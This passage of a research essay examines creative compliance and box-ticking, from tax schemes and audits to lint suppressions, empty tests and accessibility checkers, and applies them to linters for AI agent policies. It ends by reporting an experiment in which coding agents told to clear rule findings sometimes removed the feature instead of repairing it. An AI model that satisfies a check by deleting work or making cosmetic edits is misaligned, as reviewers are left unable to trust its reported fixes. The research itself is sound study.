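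Demands for certainty also tend to turn principles back into rules. Regulators publish examples to explain a principle, and companies then treat the examples as the new boundary. In the Ramsay case, which established the British courts' approach, the judges remarked that a circle of self-cancelling transactions had no business purpose and was "all over by lunch". Designers of later schemes added a business purpose, recorded it carefully in the minutes and spread the transactions over a longer period. Companies responded similarly to the wider definition of a subsidiary. Pairs of companies set up joint ventures that they owned equally, claimed that neither had control, and kept the ventures' debts out of both sets of accounts.

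Regulators were also cautious with their new powers. The panel that enforced the accounting rules began work in 1991 and announced that it would use the "true and fair" principle against creative compliance. A decade later it had never done so, and it had enforced FRS5 only once, against a small company. McBarnet still found plenty of practices that others in the field considered dubious, so a decline in creative compliance probably doesn't explain the panel's inaction. The panel more likely feared losing in court, which would have weakened the principle for every later case.

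McBarnet concludes that changing the law will not be enough unless businesses and their advisers stop treating law as raw material for avoidance. The evidence for this remedy is weaker than the evidence for the problem. Tax authorities in Britain and Australia were then starting to promote paying tax as a mark of good citizenship, and the main evidence of success was a remark by the head of the British authority that a similar approach had worked in the Netherlands. The collapse of the energy company Enron soon drew more attention to the question. McBarnet (2006), in *After Enron will 'Whiter than White Collar Crime' Still Wash?*, argues that prosecutors may have missed an opportunity to challenge creative compliance directly, although the scandal led other people to question the legitimacy of such compliance.

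A linter needs tests with definite answers, so it cannot apply an instruction such as "look at the substance". That rules out this remedy, and the objection about fair notice mostly no longer applies. An organisation can still adopt the principle outside the software, for instance by telling policy authors that an edit which clears a finding without fixing the problem does not count as a fix, but people would have to enforce it. A language model used as the checker can apply a broad standard such as "the escalation procedure must be workable", but the objection about fair notice then returns, because an author whose policy is rejected may not know what to change. The model may also be wrong, as it often was about contradictions in the study of 100 files.

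### Inspecting the controls instead of the work

The difficulty for auditors, unlike tax inspectors, is that they have to judge work they mostly cannot watch. Power (1999), in *The Audit Society*, argues that political demands for accountability spread auditing well beyond company accounts, and that organisations responded by formalising their performance so that it could be audited. For example, a hospital that cannot show an auditor every operation can still show a written procedure for reviewing surgical errors, a committee that meets every month and a signed form for each meeting. In what Power calls the "control of control", the auditor checks these and may never assess any surgery.

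On this account, an audit changes the organisation it measures. Staff spend time producing records, and work that leaves a good record is favoured over work that does not. The organisation gradually adopts the values built into the audit, often with unintended harm. The public may also be more reassured by the result than the audit justifies.

Researchers dispute how far this describes society as a whole. *Debating the 'Power' of Audit* (Humphrey and Owen, 2000) is a critical but constructive review of the book, while *There is no such thing as audit society* (Maltby, 2007) rejects the book's diagnosis. The thesis is hard to test because "audit" can mean anything from a check of company accounts to an inspection of university teaching, and a growing number of audits would not show that the audited work had become worse. To show that, researchers would have to compare similar organisations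 with and without audits, or the same organisations before and after audits were introduced.

Power (2022) revisits the thesis in *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?*, with a self-critical account of how it came about. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* addresses a gap in the theory. It is easy to see why organisations adopt doubtful practices that make them look legitimate, but harder to explain how they do so and why the practices keep growing despite criticism from academics and practitioners. The paper's proposed answer is the audit trail. Keeping one produces records for an auditor and also shapes the habits of the people who keep it.

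The mechanism applies to policy checkers whether or not the historical claim is right. A policy is a control on an agent, and a linter inspects the control without observing the agent's work. The basic mode of Microsoft's `agt verify` is even further removed from that work, because it only looks for installed components. The pressure to be auditable could also affect how teams write policies. Suppose a team has a well-tested procedure for failed payments in its application code. A linter that reads only Markdown files will report the procedure as missing, so the team writes a second version in prose to clear the finding. The team then has to maintain both versions, which can become inconsistent.

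Human auditors inspect systems of control partly because they could never afford to check every operation or every lesson. Software can check each line of a policy at almost no cost, and it can also record each call that an agent makes to a tool. An organisation that examines only the text of its policies therefore has less excuse on grounds of cost than Power's auditors had.

### Gaps between policy, practice and goals

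Sociologists have studied organisations that adopt a procedure and then ignore it. John Meyer and Brian Rowan, in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because other people expect them, whether or not the structures help with the work. Having the structure brings legitimacy, which helps an organisation survive, but following it closely could get in the way of the work. Organisations can avoid this conflict by decoupling the structure from the work, which means keeping the structure on paper, letting staff carry on much as before and avoiding close inspection.

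Lauren Edelman applied this idea to American civil rights law in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992). Laws against discrimination at work gave little detail about what employers had to do, so employers created visible signs of compliance, such as equal opportunity offices and written anti-discrimination rules. These structures are symbolic because they show attention to the law whether or not they change who gets hired. They may also lead to real improvements, and Edelman did not claim that they were always a sham. In later work, Edelman and colleagues found that judges came to accept these structures as evidence of fair treatment, which meant that employers had helped to decide what the law required of them.

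In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of "decoupling". An organisation may fail to follow its policy, or it may follow the policy faithfully without achieving the policy's goal. They argued that closer monitoring makes it harder for organisations to keep policies they don't follow, and so makes the second kind more common.

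A policy might require a manager to approve every payment an agent makes. If the agent's software never sends the approval requests, the organisation is not following the policy. If the software sends 300 requests a day and the manager approves them all without reading them, everyone is following the policy but it protects nobody. An inspector who compared the policy with the logs would quickly find the missing requests, but the unread ones would look like perfect compliance.

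For an AI agent, the size of each gap depends on the type of policy. When software enforces the rules, it runs the policy text directly, so a policy rarely goes unpractised except in cases such as a rule left in log-only mode. The software will also enforce a rule that misses its goal, like the discount rule that accepts any quantity above zero. With a prose policy, both gaps are possible because the model may not follow the text.

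Meyer and Rowan's account also depends on staff who know which policies are only for show. An agent lacks this information unless someone supplies it. If an author adds "Report every error to the security team" only to satisfy a linter, the sentence enters the model's context along with the serious instructions, and the agent may act on it. The security team could then receive hundreds of messages about missing files. Empty rules that employees would ignore might therefore do more harm in an agent policy, although this is an inference from how the files work and researchers have not measured it.

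A linter's rules can be based on common practice, even though the linter itself cannot defer to it as Edelman's judges did. AgentLinter, for example, takes ideas for new rules from its highest-scoring agents. If authors adopt a habit that raises their scores without improving their agents, the habit may become a requirement for everyone else.

### Corporate compliance programmes

Many areas of American law reduce or remove a company's liability for wrongdoing if it can show that it had an "effective" internal compliance programme (Krawiec, 2003, *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*). These programmes typically include a code of conduct, training and internal monitoring. Reducing liability in this way makes sense only if the programmes reduce wrongdoing. Krawiec reviewed the research and found little evidence that they do, and growing evidence that they do not.

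The explanation is similar to the problem with linters. A company can easily copy the outward features of a good programme, and a court will struggle to tell whether the programme worked, especially after an offence. Under federal sentencing guidelines, a failure to prevent the offence does not by itself prove that a programme was ineffective. This is fair, because no programme can stop every employee from breaking the law, but it means that even the most obvious sign of failure is not conclusive.

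Krawiec identifies two harms. Companies that profit from misconduct can protect themselves with a convincing imitation of a compliance programme, so the law deters them less. Honest companies also waste money on compliance, because a court may treat them harshly if an employee breaks the law and their programme falls short of the industry standard. Krawiec cites an estimate that put American spending on diversity training alone at 200 to 300 million dollars a year, with mixed results. Some of the pressure to spend comes from the lawyers and consultants who sell compliance services and also help determine what an incomplete law means in practice.

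This evidence is limited because Krawiec reviewed other people's studies more than two decades ago, and a lack of evidence that programmes work is weaker than proof that they fail. Krawiec also thinks that most managers are sincere and may use their programmes to prevent wrongdoing, and argues mainly against rewarding a company merely for having a programme.

The same incentive arises whenever passing a check brings its own benefit, such as permission to deploy or a grade to show customers. The same waste can occur too, since an author with a sound policy may have to add headings it does not need. Unlike linters, courts can call witnesses and reject a programme as a sham. A linter has no evidence beyond the files and settings it reads, so an imitation that contains the right text will always pass.

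### When the form and the purpose come apart in other ways

A policy adopted for show can later become real practice. András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) followed a government agency in a post-communist country over several years. The agency adopted a formal policy but at first did not put it into practice. However, the people it brought in to maintain the appearance believed in the policy, and as their influence grew, the policy became the agency's real practice. This single case shows that such a change can happen, but not how often it does.

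Something similar could happen to an agent policy. A new colleague might open the file, see an "Error handling" heading followed by one uninformative sentence, and write the missing procedure. The heading would then have helped by making the gap visible. But it could equally well hide the gap, because the linter stops reporting the problem once the heading is there. Which effect is more common probably depends on whether anyone rereads the file. In Tilcsik's agency, people committed to the policy brought about the change, and a linter cannot create that commitment.

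People also break the letter of a rule to serve its purpose. In *Creative Non-compliance*, Meers, Halliday and Tomlinson (2021) studied how people in the UK responded to the 2020 Covid-19 lockdown. They ran online focus groups and interviewed 47 of the participants, 38 of whom said they had broken the restrictions. The researchers chose participants for variety, so this proportion does not apply to the whole country. They were interested in how people justified themselves.

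Many participants said they had kept to the spirit of the rules. One man gave the example of someone who buys a neighbour's shopping and carries it into her kitchen. That would break the rule against entering other people's homes, but he thought people did such things because they believed it was for the best. Participants were much harsher about a senior government adviser who had driven more than 200 miles to a family property during the lockdown and insisted he had followed the rules. Several thought he had used the letter of the rules to defeat their purpose.

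Meers and colleagues present this as the opposite of creative compliance. An obvious weakness is that people who want to break a rule have every reason to persuade themselves that its purpose allows them to. Participants were usually confident that they understood the lockdown's general principles but much less sure of the details. In a pandemic, a mistaken judgement could also harm people who had no say in it.

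Policy authors can face the same choice. Suppose a hospital's agent has three instruction files for three kinds of task, and each contains the line "Never change a prescribed dose." A linter reports the repetition. Deleting two of the copies would clear the finding, but the agent might then carry out some tasks without loading the rule. An author who keeps all three copies serves the policy's purpose better than one who deletes two, so an open finding doesn't prove carelessness. The lockdown participants could explain themselves to a police officer or a neighbour, but a linter will keep reporting the repetition even if the author has a good reason for it.

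### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, offers a rare chance to see how organisations respond to a mandatory check on AI. Employers in the city that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must obtain an independent audit for racial and sex bias every year, publish the results, and notify applicants that they use the tool. The law sets fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day but does not require a tool to achieve any particular result.

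A few months after the law took effect, 155 students searched for the audits and notices as if they were applying for jobs. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that of the 391 employers they checked, 18 had published an audit and 13 had published a notice. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers had published both.

These figures may not reflect widespread disobedience, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those of people. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, depending on how they describe their decisions. When the researchers contacted employers, 26 replied, and 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Outsiders cannot check these claims.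 If there is no audit, the employer may be breaking the law or may have no tool to audit, an ambiguity the study calls "null compliance".

The published results were suspiciously good. The main measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Of the 386 ratios in the audits the students found, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below this threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A bad result could help someone sue the employer, so an employer may prefer to risk a fine for not publishing.

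Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for longer and found 116 audits in 44 published reports. This larger collection looks worse, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. More importantly, it shows that an audit can follow the law and still reveal very little. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, which the law allows when there are too few records. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores at random. An audit of a scoring tool compares the share of each group that scores above the median. With random scores, that share will be about half in every large group, so the ratios will be close to 1 however biased the real tool may be.

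Missing data can do almost as much damage. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the calculations left those people out. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far this could change the results. In the example above, suppose the tool also assessed 50 people whose sex nobody had recorded. If all of them were women, the selection rate for women would be somewhere between these limits:

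```
lowest:   40 / (100 + 50)         = 26.7%, so the ratio is 0.53
highest:  (40 + 50) / (100 + 50)  = 60%,   so the ratio is 1.2
```

A reported ratio of 0.8 could therefore be consistent with anything from severe bias against women to an advantage for them. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in the audits could have been below 0.8. If the missing people had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the figure would fall to 28%. One auditor still said that tools had "passed" its standards in audits with no demographic data for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

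According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that New York City's enforcement of the law was "ineffective", partly because the city handled complaints poorly and reviewed compliance inaccurately.

In policy checking, too, an author can decide whether a rule applies, for example by renaming a file or changing a data classification. Unlike the New York researchers, organisations can keep a list of their own agents and notice when one has no policy. A policy check, like the audits with random scores, can run correctly and produce a number without having any connection to the system it is supposed to test. The fear of lawsuits applies less well to policy linters, since most of their findings never become public.

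### Who benefits from a requirement

The New York studies observed employers from the outside. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) watched a development team decide which requirements to take seriously. The team worked at a startup that makes AI software for industrial training. The startup's products did not count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but its managers wanted to prepare for the duties that apply to high-risk systems. In November 2025, eight employees spent 90 minutes discussing 14 requirements from the Act and placing their plans for each on a grid of effort against impact.

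Some requirements matched what the team already wanted. The Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, and the developers wanted better logs to investigate errors that customers reported, so they installed one tool for both purposes. Other requirements covered things the team was already doing, such as making it clear to users that they were dealing with AI, so the team only had to document them.

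Technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management fell in the high-effort, low-impact corner of the grid, which the team labelled the "Money Pit". The developers judged the documentation's benefits beyond compliance to be "negligible". They already looked for risks when they tested and reviewed code, and they saw the formal risk process as something for auditors. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that people are likely to treat a requirement as box-ticking when they think it serves outside verification and does nothing for users or for their own work.

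Lack of benefit was only one reason for the reluctance. The Act provides for a simplified technical documentation template for small companies, but 18 months after the law's enactment it had not appeared, so the team did not know whether to write the full documentation or wait. The workshop did not remove the time pressure either. Afterwards, seven of the eight participants agreed that governance competed with improving the product.

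The study is small and followed the team's work for eight weeks. One of its two authors was the startup's AI governance officer, although an outside researcher helped to run the workshop. The study recorded what people thought of the requirements but did not test whether they wrote worse documents for the ones they disliked. It therefore does not establish that people who see no benefit in a requirement comply with it only in form, though this is plausible.

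It does fit the cost model for policy authors, in which a cosmetic fix is less attractive when the author personally benefits more from a real one. A developer who has spent a night looking for the cause of a failure may respond to a finding about missing logs with a real fix. A policy author may not do the same for an undefined term without seeing how an agent might misread it. A linter can print that explanation next to the finding, but people in the workshop came to see the value of some requirements by questioning them and comparing them with their own plans. One participant said afterwards that governance now seemed less like "a necessary evil". An author who doubts a linter's explanation has nobody to argue with, and can clear the finding without being convinced.

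## How programmers respond to automated warnings

Programmers are a closer comparison for policy authors than taxpayers or employers are, because they also have to satisfy linters. A code linter may report anything from a badly named variable to a likely security flaw, and many teams run one on every change. The evidence still applies to agent policies only by analogy, since nobody seems to have checked whether people treat warnings about instructions the way they treat warnings about code. Programmers who think a linter is wrong can also switch off the warning with a visible marker in the code, called a suppression, which many policy authors can't do.

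### How a suppression works

This line of Python contains a suppression for Pylint, a popular linter. It comes from an example that Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*:

```python
class code_reader:  # pylint: disable=invalid-name
```

Pylint checks that class names look like `CodeReader`, so it would normally report `code_reader` as an invalid name. Python ignores the comment after the `#`, so the program runs exactly as before, but Pylint reads the comment and leaves this one type of warning out of its report. It still reports any other problem on the line.

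The comment's position determines what else it hides. A comment at the end of a line covers only that line. One on its own line inside a block, such as a function, covers the rest of the block, and one at the top of a file covers the whole file, including code added later. Many linters also let a team turn off a check for an entire project in a configuration file. Someone who adds a one-line suppression has normally seen the warning it hides, but a project-wide setting also hides warnings about future code, which nobody has seen.

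### What happens to suppressions over time

Hu and colleagues searched 46 popular open-source Python projects that use Pylint, totaling 6.7 million lines of code. They found 7,357 suppressions, about one for every 900 lines. Fourteen projects had none, and one had 3,200. More than a third of the suppressions concerned conventions such as naming and code style, and only 39 concerned security. The projects silenced more warnings than this count suggests, because it excludes configuration files, which 26 of them also used to filter warnings.

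They then followed ten of the projects through their version histories. The number of suppressions generally grew over time. When programmers removed a suppression, they usually did so within months, often by accident while changing something else. The rest could stay for years, and one project still had suppressions in August 2023 from April 2015.

In their latest versions, the ten projects had 1,873 suppressions, of which 952 (50.8%) hid no current warning. If someone renames `code_reader` to `CodeReader`, for example, the warning goes away but the suppression comment stays until somebody deletes it. Changes to the linter can also make suppressions useless. Pylint's developers renamed one check, which left 99 suppressions with the old name and no effect. The share of useless suppressions varied widely between projects, with 3 of 104 in one and 136 of 138 in another.

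A leftover suppression comment does little harm until new code triggers the warning it covers. Hu and colleagues examined 1,537 suppression histories and found 59 cases in which a suppression later hid more warnings than before, at least 184 in total. One suppression at the top of a test file hid three warnings at first and later hid 56 more, all of them about a different part of the program and at least 264 lines further down. In 36 of the 59 cases, the person whose edit triggered the new warnings had not added the suppression and may not have known it was there.

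Broad suppressions caused most of these cases:

| Scope | Suppressions in latest versions | Hiding nothing | Cases of later hiding new warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1,027 | 473 (46%) | 4 |
| Block | 674 | 409 (61%) | 18 |
| Function | 61 | 29 (48%) | 1 |
| Class | 7 | 3 (43%) | 2 |
| File | 104 | 38 (37%) | 34 |

The last column comes from the projects' histories and the others from their latest versions, so dividing the last column by any of the others would not give an exact rate. Even so, file-level suppressions make up only about 6% of the total but more than half of the cases. A suppression can therefore be right when someone writes it and later hide a real problem without anyone intending it.

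Exceptions also pile up in files that look more like agent policies. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) studied nine years of changes to a public collection of detection rules, which search computer logs for signs of an attack. The rules are YAML files, like Microsoft's agent policies. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers usually add an exclusion so that the rule ignores a particular program or account. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Each exclusion may have been sensible, but removing one means finding out why it was added and whether the reason still applies, which is nobody's job. Some teams put expiry dates on exceptions or use tools that report unused ones.

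### Why programmers suppress warnings

To study motives, Hu and colleagues looked for cases that somebody had explained. They read 46 Python commits (saved sets of changes) whose descriptions mentioned linting. Half of the commits added suppressions and half removed them. Where nobody had stated a reason, they tried to infer it from the code. They also wrote to 35 developers, and 11 replied. Finally, they examined 46 student projects in Java and JavaScript, in which students had to list and justify the warnings they had decided not to fix. The study counts these warnings as suppressed, although the students simply left them in the code.

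The result was 459 reasons for 446 warnings, since a warning can have more than one:

| Reason | Python projects | Student projects | Share of all reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | 63 | 95 | 34.4% |
| Developer's decision | 100 | 23 | 26.8% |
| Poor configuration | 0 | 97 | 21.1% |
| Misleading message | 12 | 19 | 6.8% |
| Problem in third-party code | 9 | 19 | 6.1% |
| Unknown | 22 | 0 | 4.8% |

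Most of these are not evasion. When a warning is a false positive, there is no problem to hide. In the student projects, 51 false positives occurred because a component of the linter could not read two common JavaScript keywords and so reported necessary code as unnecessary. Following a false warning can do damage. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes a linter that reported a field as unused and advised deleting it, which would have broken the program. A later version of the linter corrected the mistake.

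Poorly configured checks can also produce warnings when there is no real problem. One check flagged any function with a complexity score above 4, although published advice suggests a limit of about 10. When a message is misleading, the problem is real but the programmer does not realise it. For example, some students left out the word `new` when creating an object and got a linter warning to rename the function, when they needed to add `new`.

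The remaining 123 cases were the developers' own decisions. They understood the warning and agreed that it was accurate, but didn't act on it. In 74 cases they preferred a different coding convention, and in 15 the code was unfinished. In the other 34 they thought the fix would take too much work for too little benefit, such as documenting 21 functions that already seemed clear enough. These 34 cases, 7.4% of all reasons, are the closest to the policy author in the cost model who leaves a problem in place because fixing it takes too long, though these programmers still left the warning where a colleague could find it.

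The sample probably makes programmers look better than they are. Someone who silences a warning just to pass a required check has little reason to admit it in a commit message or to a researcher. The students had an incentive to fix every warning they couldn't justify, and the researchers dropped 34 warnings that students had left unfixed by mistake. The mix of projects also affects the percentages. All 97 cases of poor configuration come from student JavaScript. In the Python projects alone, the most common reason (49%) was that the developer disagreed with an accurate warning or chose not to act on it, followed by false positives (31%).

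An earlier study, *Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023), avoids some of this bias because its sample did not depend on anyone having given an explanation. It examined 1,425 Java projects that refer to FindBugs or its successor SpotBugs, two tools that look for likely bugs. Programmers can silence these tools in a configuration file or with an annotation, a marker next to the code. The study found 8,298 suppressed bug patterns in configuration files and 2,943 in annotations. Configuration files can silence a check across a whole project, but only about a tenth of their entries did so, and most applied to a single class or method.

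Two of the researchers then classified 368 of the configuration entries and 340 of the annotations by reading the code:

| Reason | Configuration files | Annotations |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | 5% | 4% |
| Code matches the warning but needs no change | 68% | 61% |
| Real problem left in place | 27% | 34% |

Liargkovas and colleagues defined false positives more narrowly than the later study by Hu and colleagues, which reported a far higher share. They counted a false positive only when the tool had misidentified the code. If the tool identified the code correctly but wrongly assumed that it was a problem, they put the case in the second row, along with warnings about test code and automatically generated files. Counting those wrong assumptions as false positives would raise the share to 45% for configuration files and 38% for annotations, both above Hu and colleagues' 34.4%.

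The third row is less reassuring, because between a quarter and a third of these suppressions covered a problem that the researchers considered real. Of the 116 such problems covered by annotations, 96 looked easy to fix. The share of real problems is probably a better guide than the 7.4% to how often a suppression leaves a problem in the code, although the projects use another language and other tools. It doesn't show how many programmers were evading the check, because the researchers inferred their reasons from the code instead of asking them. Some of the annotations may have been reminders to fix the problem later.

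Both studies start from suppressions, so they can't show how often programmers fixed a warning instead, or rewrote code to get rid of it without solving the problem. A programmer who wanted to hide a problem would probably rewrite the code, because a suppression draws attention to the problem.

### Tests that run code without checking it

Software tests offer a way to look for that hidden behaviour. Many companies require a minimum level of code coverage, which is the share of a program's lines that run during its tests. A test is supposed to run some code and then make an assertion, a statement that the result must match. Coverage counts only the running. This invented test has no assertion:

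```python
def test_refund():
    issue_refund(order=1042, amount=30)
```

Every line of `issue_refund` that runs counts as covered, but the test would still pass if the function paid out $3,000. Adding `assert total_refunded(1042) == 30` would catch the error.

Martin Fowler's *Assertion Free Testing* (2004) describes a consultancy that proudly showed a client its tests, which all passed but contained no assertions. Fowler heard the story from a friend of a friend, and adds that such tests are not quite useless because they reveal code that crashes. The Daily WTF's *SelfAsserting Test Supremacy* describes a similar case, in which a team required its contractors to write tests and got 75% coverage with no assertions. After the team explained why assertions matter, the contractors sent back a few hundred tests that set an object's name and then asserted that the object had that name.

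These stories are weak evidence, but researchers have measured how often tests run code without checking it. They empty a method (a named piece of code) and rerun the tests. If no test fails, the method is "pseudo-tested". *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues, 2018) found such methods in all 21 of the open-source Java projects it examined, making up between 1% and 46% of the methods analysed in each project. The researchers discussed 101 examples with the developers of three projects, who thought only 30 were worth more testing.

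In *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021), Betka and Wagner looked for pseudo-tested methods at a company that required 80% coverage. Of the 2,041 methods the tests ran, 291 (14%) were pseudo-tested. They examined 25 of these closely. Eight came from tests with no assertions, including one that opened and closed network connections without checking that they had worked. Three came from good tests that missed something, and the other 14 were methods, such as logging, that nobody had meant to test.

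The company's coverage target doesn't seem to explain this. The software had 89% coverage, and counting the pseudo-tested lines as uncovered would lower it to 82%, still above the target. The two experienced developers whom the researchers interviewed also said that the target was not why they wrote tests. Two employees can't speak for everyone, and few people would admit to writing tests for show, but their answers are consistent with the coverage figures.

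People also write tests that miss errors when they have nothing to gain from it. In the first study in Baral and Offutt's *An Empirical Analysis of Blind Tests*, 93 tests made a faulty program produce wrong output, but 28 of them still passed because their assertions checked the wrong part of the output. Full-time professional testers did worst, missing 9 of 17 failures, while undergraduates missed 4 of 30. In later studies, the share of such tests ranged from 39% to 95%. In one of these studies, the quality of the tests did not count towards the students' grades. A test or policy clause that looks empty is therefore poor evidence of its author's motives.

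A linter can catch the crudest cases. *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models rebuild programs from scratch, has lint rules that flag a test with no assertions, a test that asserts only `True`, and a test that checks only that the program exited normally. The contractors' second batch would pass all three rules. It would also score well under the method in *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which compared 204,673 test files by people and AI agents. The researchers rated 88.1% of the human-written assertions as strong, and a slightly smaller share of the agents', which suggests that most tests are at least meant to check something. But their method judges an assertion by its form, so comparing a result with a specific value counts as strong even if the test set that value itself a line earlier.

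### A perfect score for an unusable web page

In 2019 the web developer Manuel Matuzović set out to discover how far a page could satisfy a checker while failing its users, and published the result on the site matuzo.at as *Building the most inaccessible site possible with a perfect Lighthouse score*. Lighthouse is a tool in Google's Chrome browser that scores pages from 0 to 100, partly on accessibility, meaning whether people with disabilities can use them. Matuzović started with a simple, accessible page and made it worse in stages:

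1. Hide all the content unless two extra files load correctly.
2. Hide the content from screen readers, the software that reads pages aloud to blind users.
3. Disable every key on the keyboard.
4. Make the text the same colour as the background for people who use Windows' high-contrast mode.
5. Remove the mouse pointer and make clicking do nothing.
6. Fade the page until the text is almost invisible.

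The page still scored 100 for accessibility. By October 2021, Lighthouse had begun to detect two of the tricks. It now flagged pages that hid links and form fields from screen readers but let keyboard users reach them. Matuzović cleared this warning by making the links and fields unreachable by keyboard too, which made the page less accessible. Lighthouse also detected the faded text, but only when the page used one particular styling command. Using another command with the same visible effect restored the score.

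In a talk of the same title, published by Conffab, Matuzović tried two more checkers. One, axe, reported that the page had no way to skip repeated content, so Matuzović added a "skip" link that led nowhere. The page then passed that check, but the other checker, WAVE, reported that the link's target did not exist. Matuzović then made the link its own target, and all three tools passed the page, though none of them tested whether a person could use the link to skip anything.

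Nobody would build such a page for real customers, so the experiment shows only that an inaccessible page can get a perfect score. Matuzović borrows a more realistic example from another developer. Checkers require each image to have a text description for screen readers, but a page can pass with the description `picture.png`. A busy programmer could easily do that, much as a policy author could put one uninformative sentence under "Error handling". Matuzović uses these tools regularly and doesn't blame them. Lighthouse displays a notice that automatic checks can find only some problems and recommends manual testing.

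### What carries over to agent policies

Dos Santos and colleagues found that policy checkers also report problems that aren't real, so policy authors will often have good reason to reject a finding. A programmer can suppress such a warning with a marker in the code and leave the line as it was. Prose policies often have no such marker, so an author who needs a clean report has to change the wording, even if it was fine.

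For example, an author could clear the finding about the undefined word "unusual" by rewording the refund instruction instead of deleting it:

```diff
-Ask a manager before issuing an unusual refund.
+Ask a manager before issuing a refund that meets the review criteria.
```

If nobody has written any review criteria, the new sentence is no clearer than the old one, but it sounds more precise and may well pass the linter. An author might make this edit to evade the check, or because the old sentence seemed clear enough and there was no other way to remove the finding. A colleague reading the file later couldn't tell which, and would see no sign that the linter had flagged anything. Hu and colleagues could find all 7,357 suppressions by searching for a fixed phrase, but an edit like this leaves no such phrase to search for.

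The version history does keep the old wording, so the edit leaves some trace. To recognise it as cosmetic, however, a reviewer would have to know what the linter had reported and notice that the criteria don't exist. Structured policies can have the same problem. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that 31% of the edits that narrowed a detection rule only added a value to an existing list, so a comparison of the rules' structure could not detect them. An agent policy could change in the same way:

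```diff
 tools_exempt_from_approval:
   - search_help_pages
+  - issue_refund
```

This invented edit adds no new rule and no suppression, but the agent no longer needs approval for refunds.

Programmers also get feedback that policy authors usually don't. If a programmer deletes a field the program needs, it may stop working within minutes. A badly reworded instruction causes no error message, and the author may learn of the mistake only when an agent mishandles a refund. Cosmetic edits could therefore survive longer in policies than in code, though nobody has measured this. They may also become more common as people use AI agents to clear findings.

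Some of the evidence about what makes programmers fix real problems probably applies to policy authors too. The developers in Betka and Wagner's study said they would be most likely to improve a weak test while writing it, and would probably leave it alone if someone pointed it out in a later review. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a research survey, cites a study of 30 Java projects in which programmers more often fixed warnings that gave enough context to understand and act on the problem, though those warnings may simply have been easier to fix. Even so, a policy author is more likely to write a real definition after reading "undefined term: unusual" while drafting the refund rule, with an example of two refunds that an agent could not tell apart, than after getting only those three words from a failed gate a week later.

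Policy linters that learn from their users can also count superficial changes as fixes. If AgentLinter counts a warning as fixed whenever it disappears, it would treat the reworded refund instruction as evidence that the warning was useful.

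## What AI agents do when told to clear a finding

agnix can already rewrite a policy file without help, and a developer with a long list of findings can hand it to a coding agent and ask for a clean report. In both cases software chooses between a substantive fix and a cosmetic one. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which an agent had to clear findings in an agent policy. The closest experiments had agents repair program code, so they apply to policies by analogy. Two other studies give direct evidence of how language models behave under written rules, but neither involved a policy checker.

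Some companies already give AI a large share of this work. *WhatsCode* (Mao, Kapus and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that engineers at WhatsApp have used since 2023. Among other tasks, it matches privacy requirements, which people write in ordinary language, to automated checks. It proposes each match as an edit to a shared file, and a person reviews the edit. The share of requirements with an automated check rose from 15% to 53%. Wrong matches would raise that figure as much as right ones, so its value depends on how well the reviewers catch errors.

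The same system fixes linter warnings, and engineers have merged more than 1,000 of its changes. Some reviewers approved AI-written changes because they assumed the changes had no effect, despite descriptions to the contrary. For one type of warning, a dedicated team reviewed the fixes, and 83% of the unedited ones were merged. For another type, whose reviewers were spread across the company, the figure was 31%. Mao and colleagues attribute the gap to reviewers ignoring the proposals, so it is weak evidence about the quality of the fixes.

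### Deleting the feature that breaks the rule

Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, gave coding agents 25 proposed changes to ten open-source projects. Each change added a small feature, and together they contained 31 planted violations of project rules. For example, a module that handles stored data might import code from the web interface, or a new command might lack a required test. Another five changes were correct.

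The agents ran on three Claude models: a small one (Haiku 4.5), a medium one (Sonnet 5.5) and a large one (Fable 5.1). Each model worked on every change five times in each of these set-ups:

- **Alone:** the agent reviewed the change and fixed any problems it found.
- **Findings only:** the agent had to fix findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker. Each finding gave the location of a violation and the goal of the repair, but no code. If findings remained, the agent got a second attempt.
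- **Findings and deletion check:** CodeAssure also reported a finding if the agent removed a file that the change had added.

Wynter's company develops and sells CodeAssure.

A run counted as a repair only if all the planted violations were gone, the code compiled and the new feature was still there. With 25 changes and five runs of each, every cell in this table covers 125 runs:

| Model | Result | Alone | Findings only | Findings and deletion check |
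|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Repaired | 26% | 54% | 69% |
| Small | Feature removed | 13 runs | 19 runs | 7 runs |
| Medium | Repaired | 46% | 70% | 90% |
| Medium | Feature removed | 31 runs | 29 runs | 2 runs |
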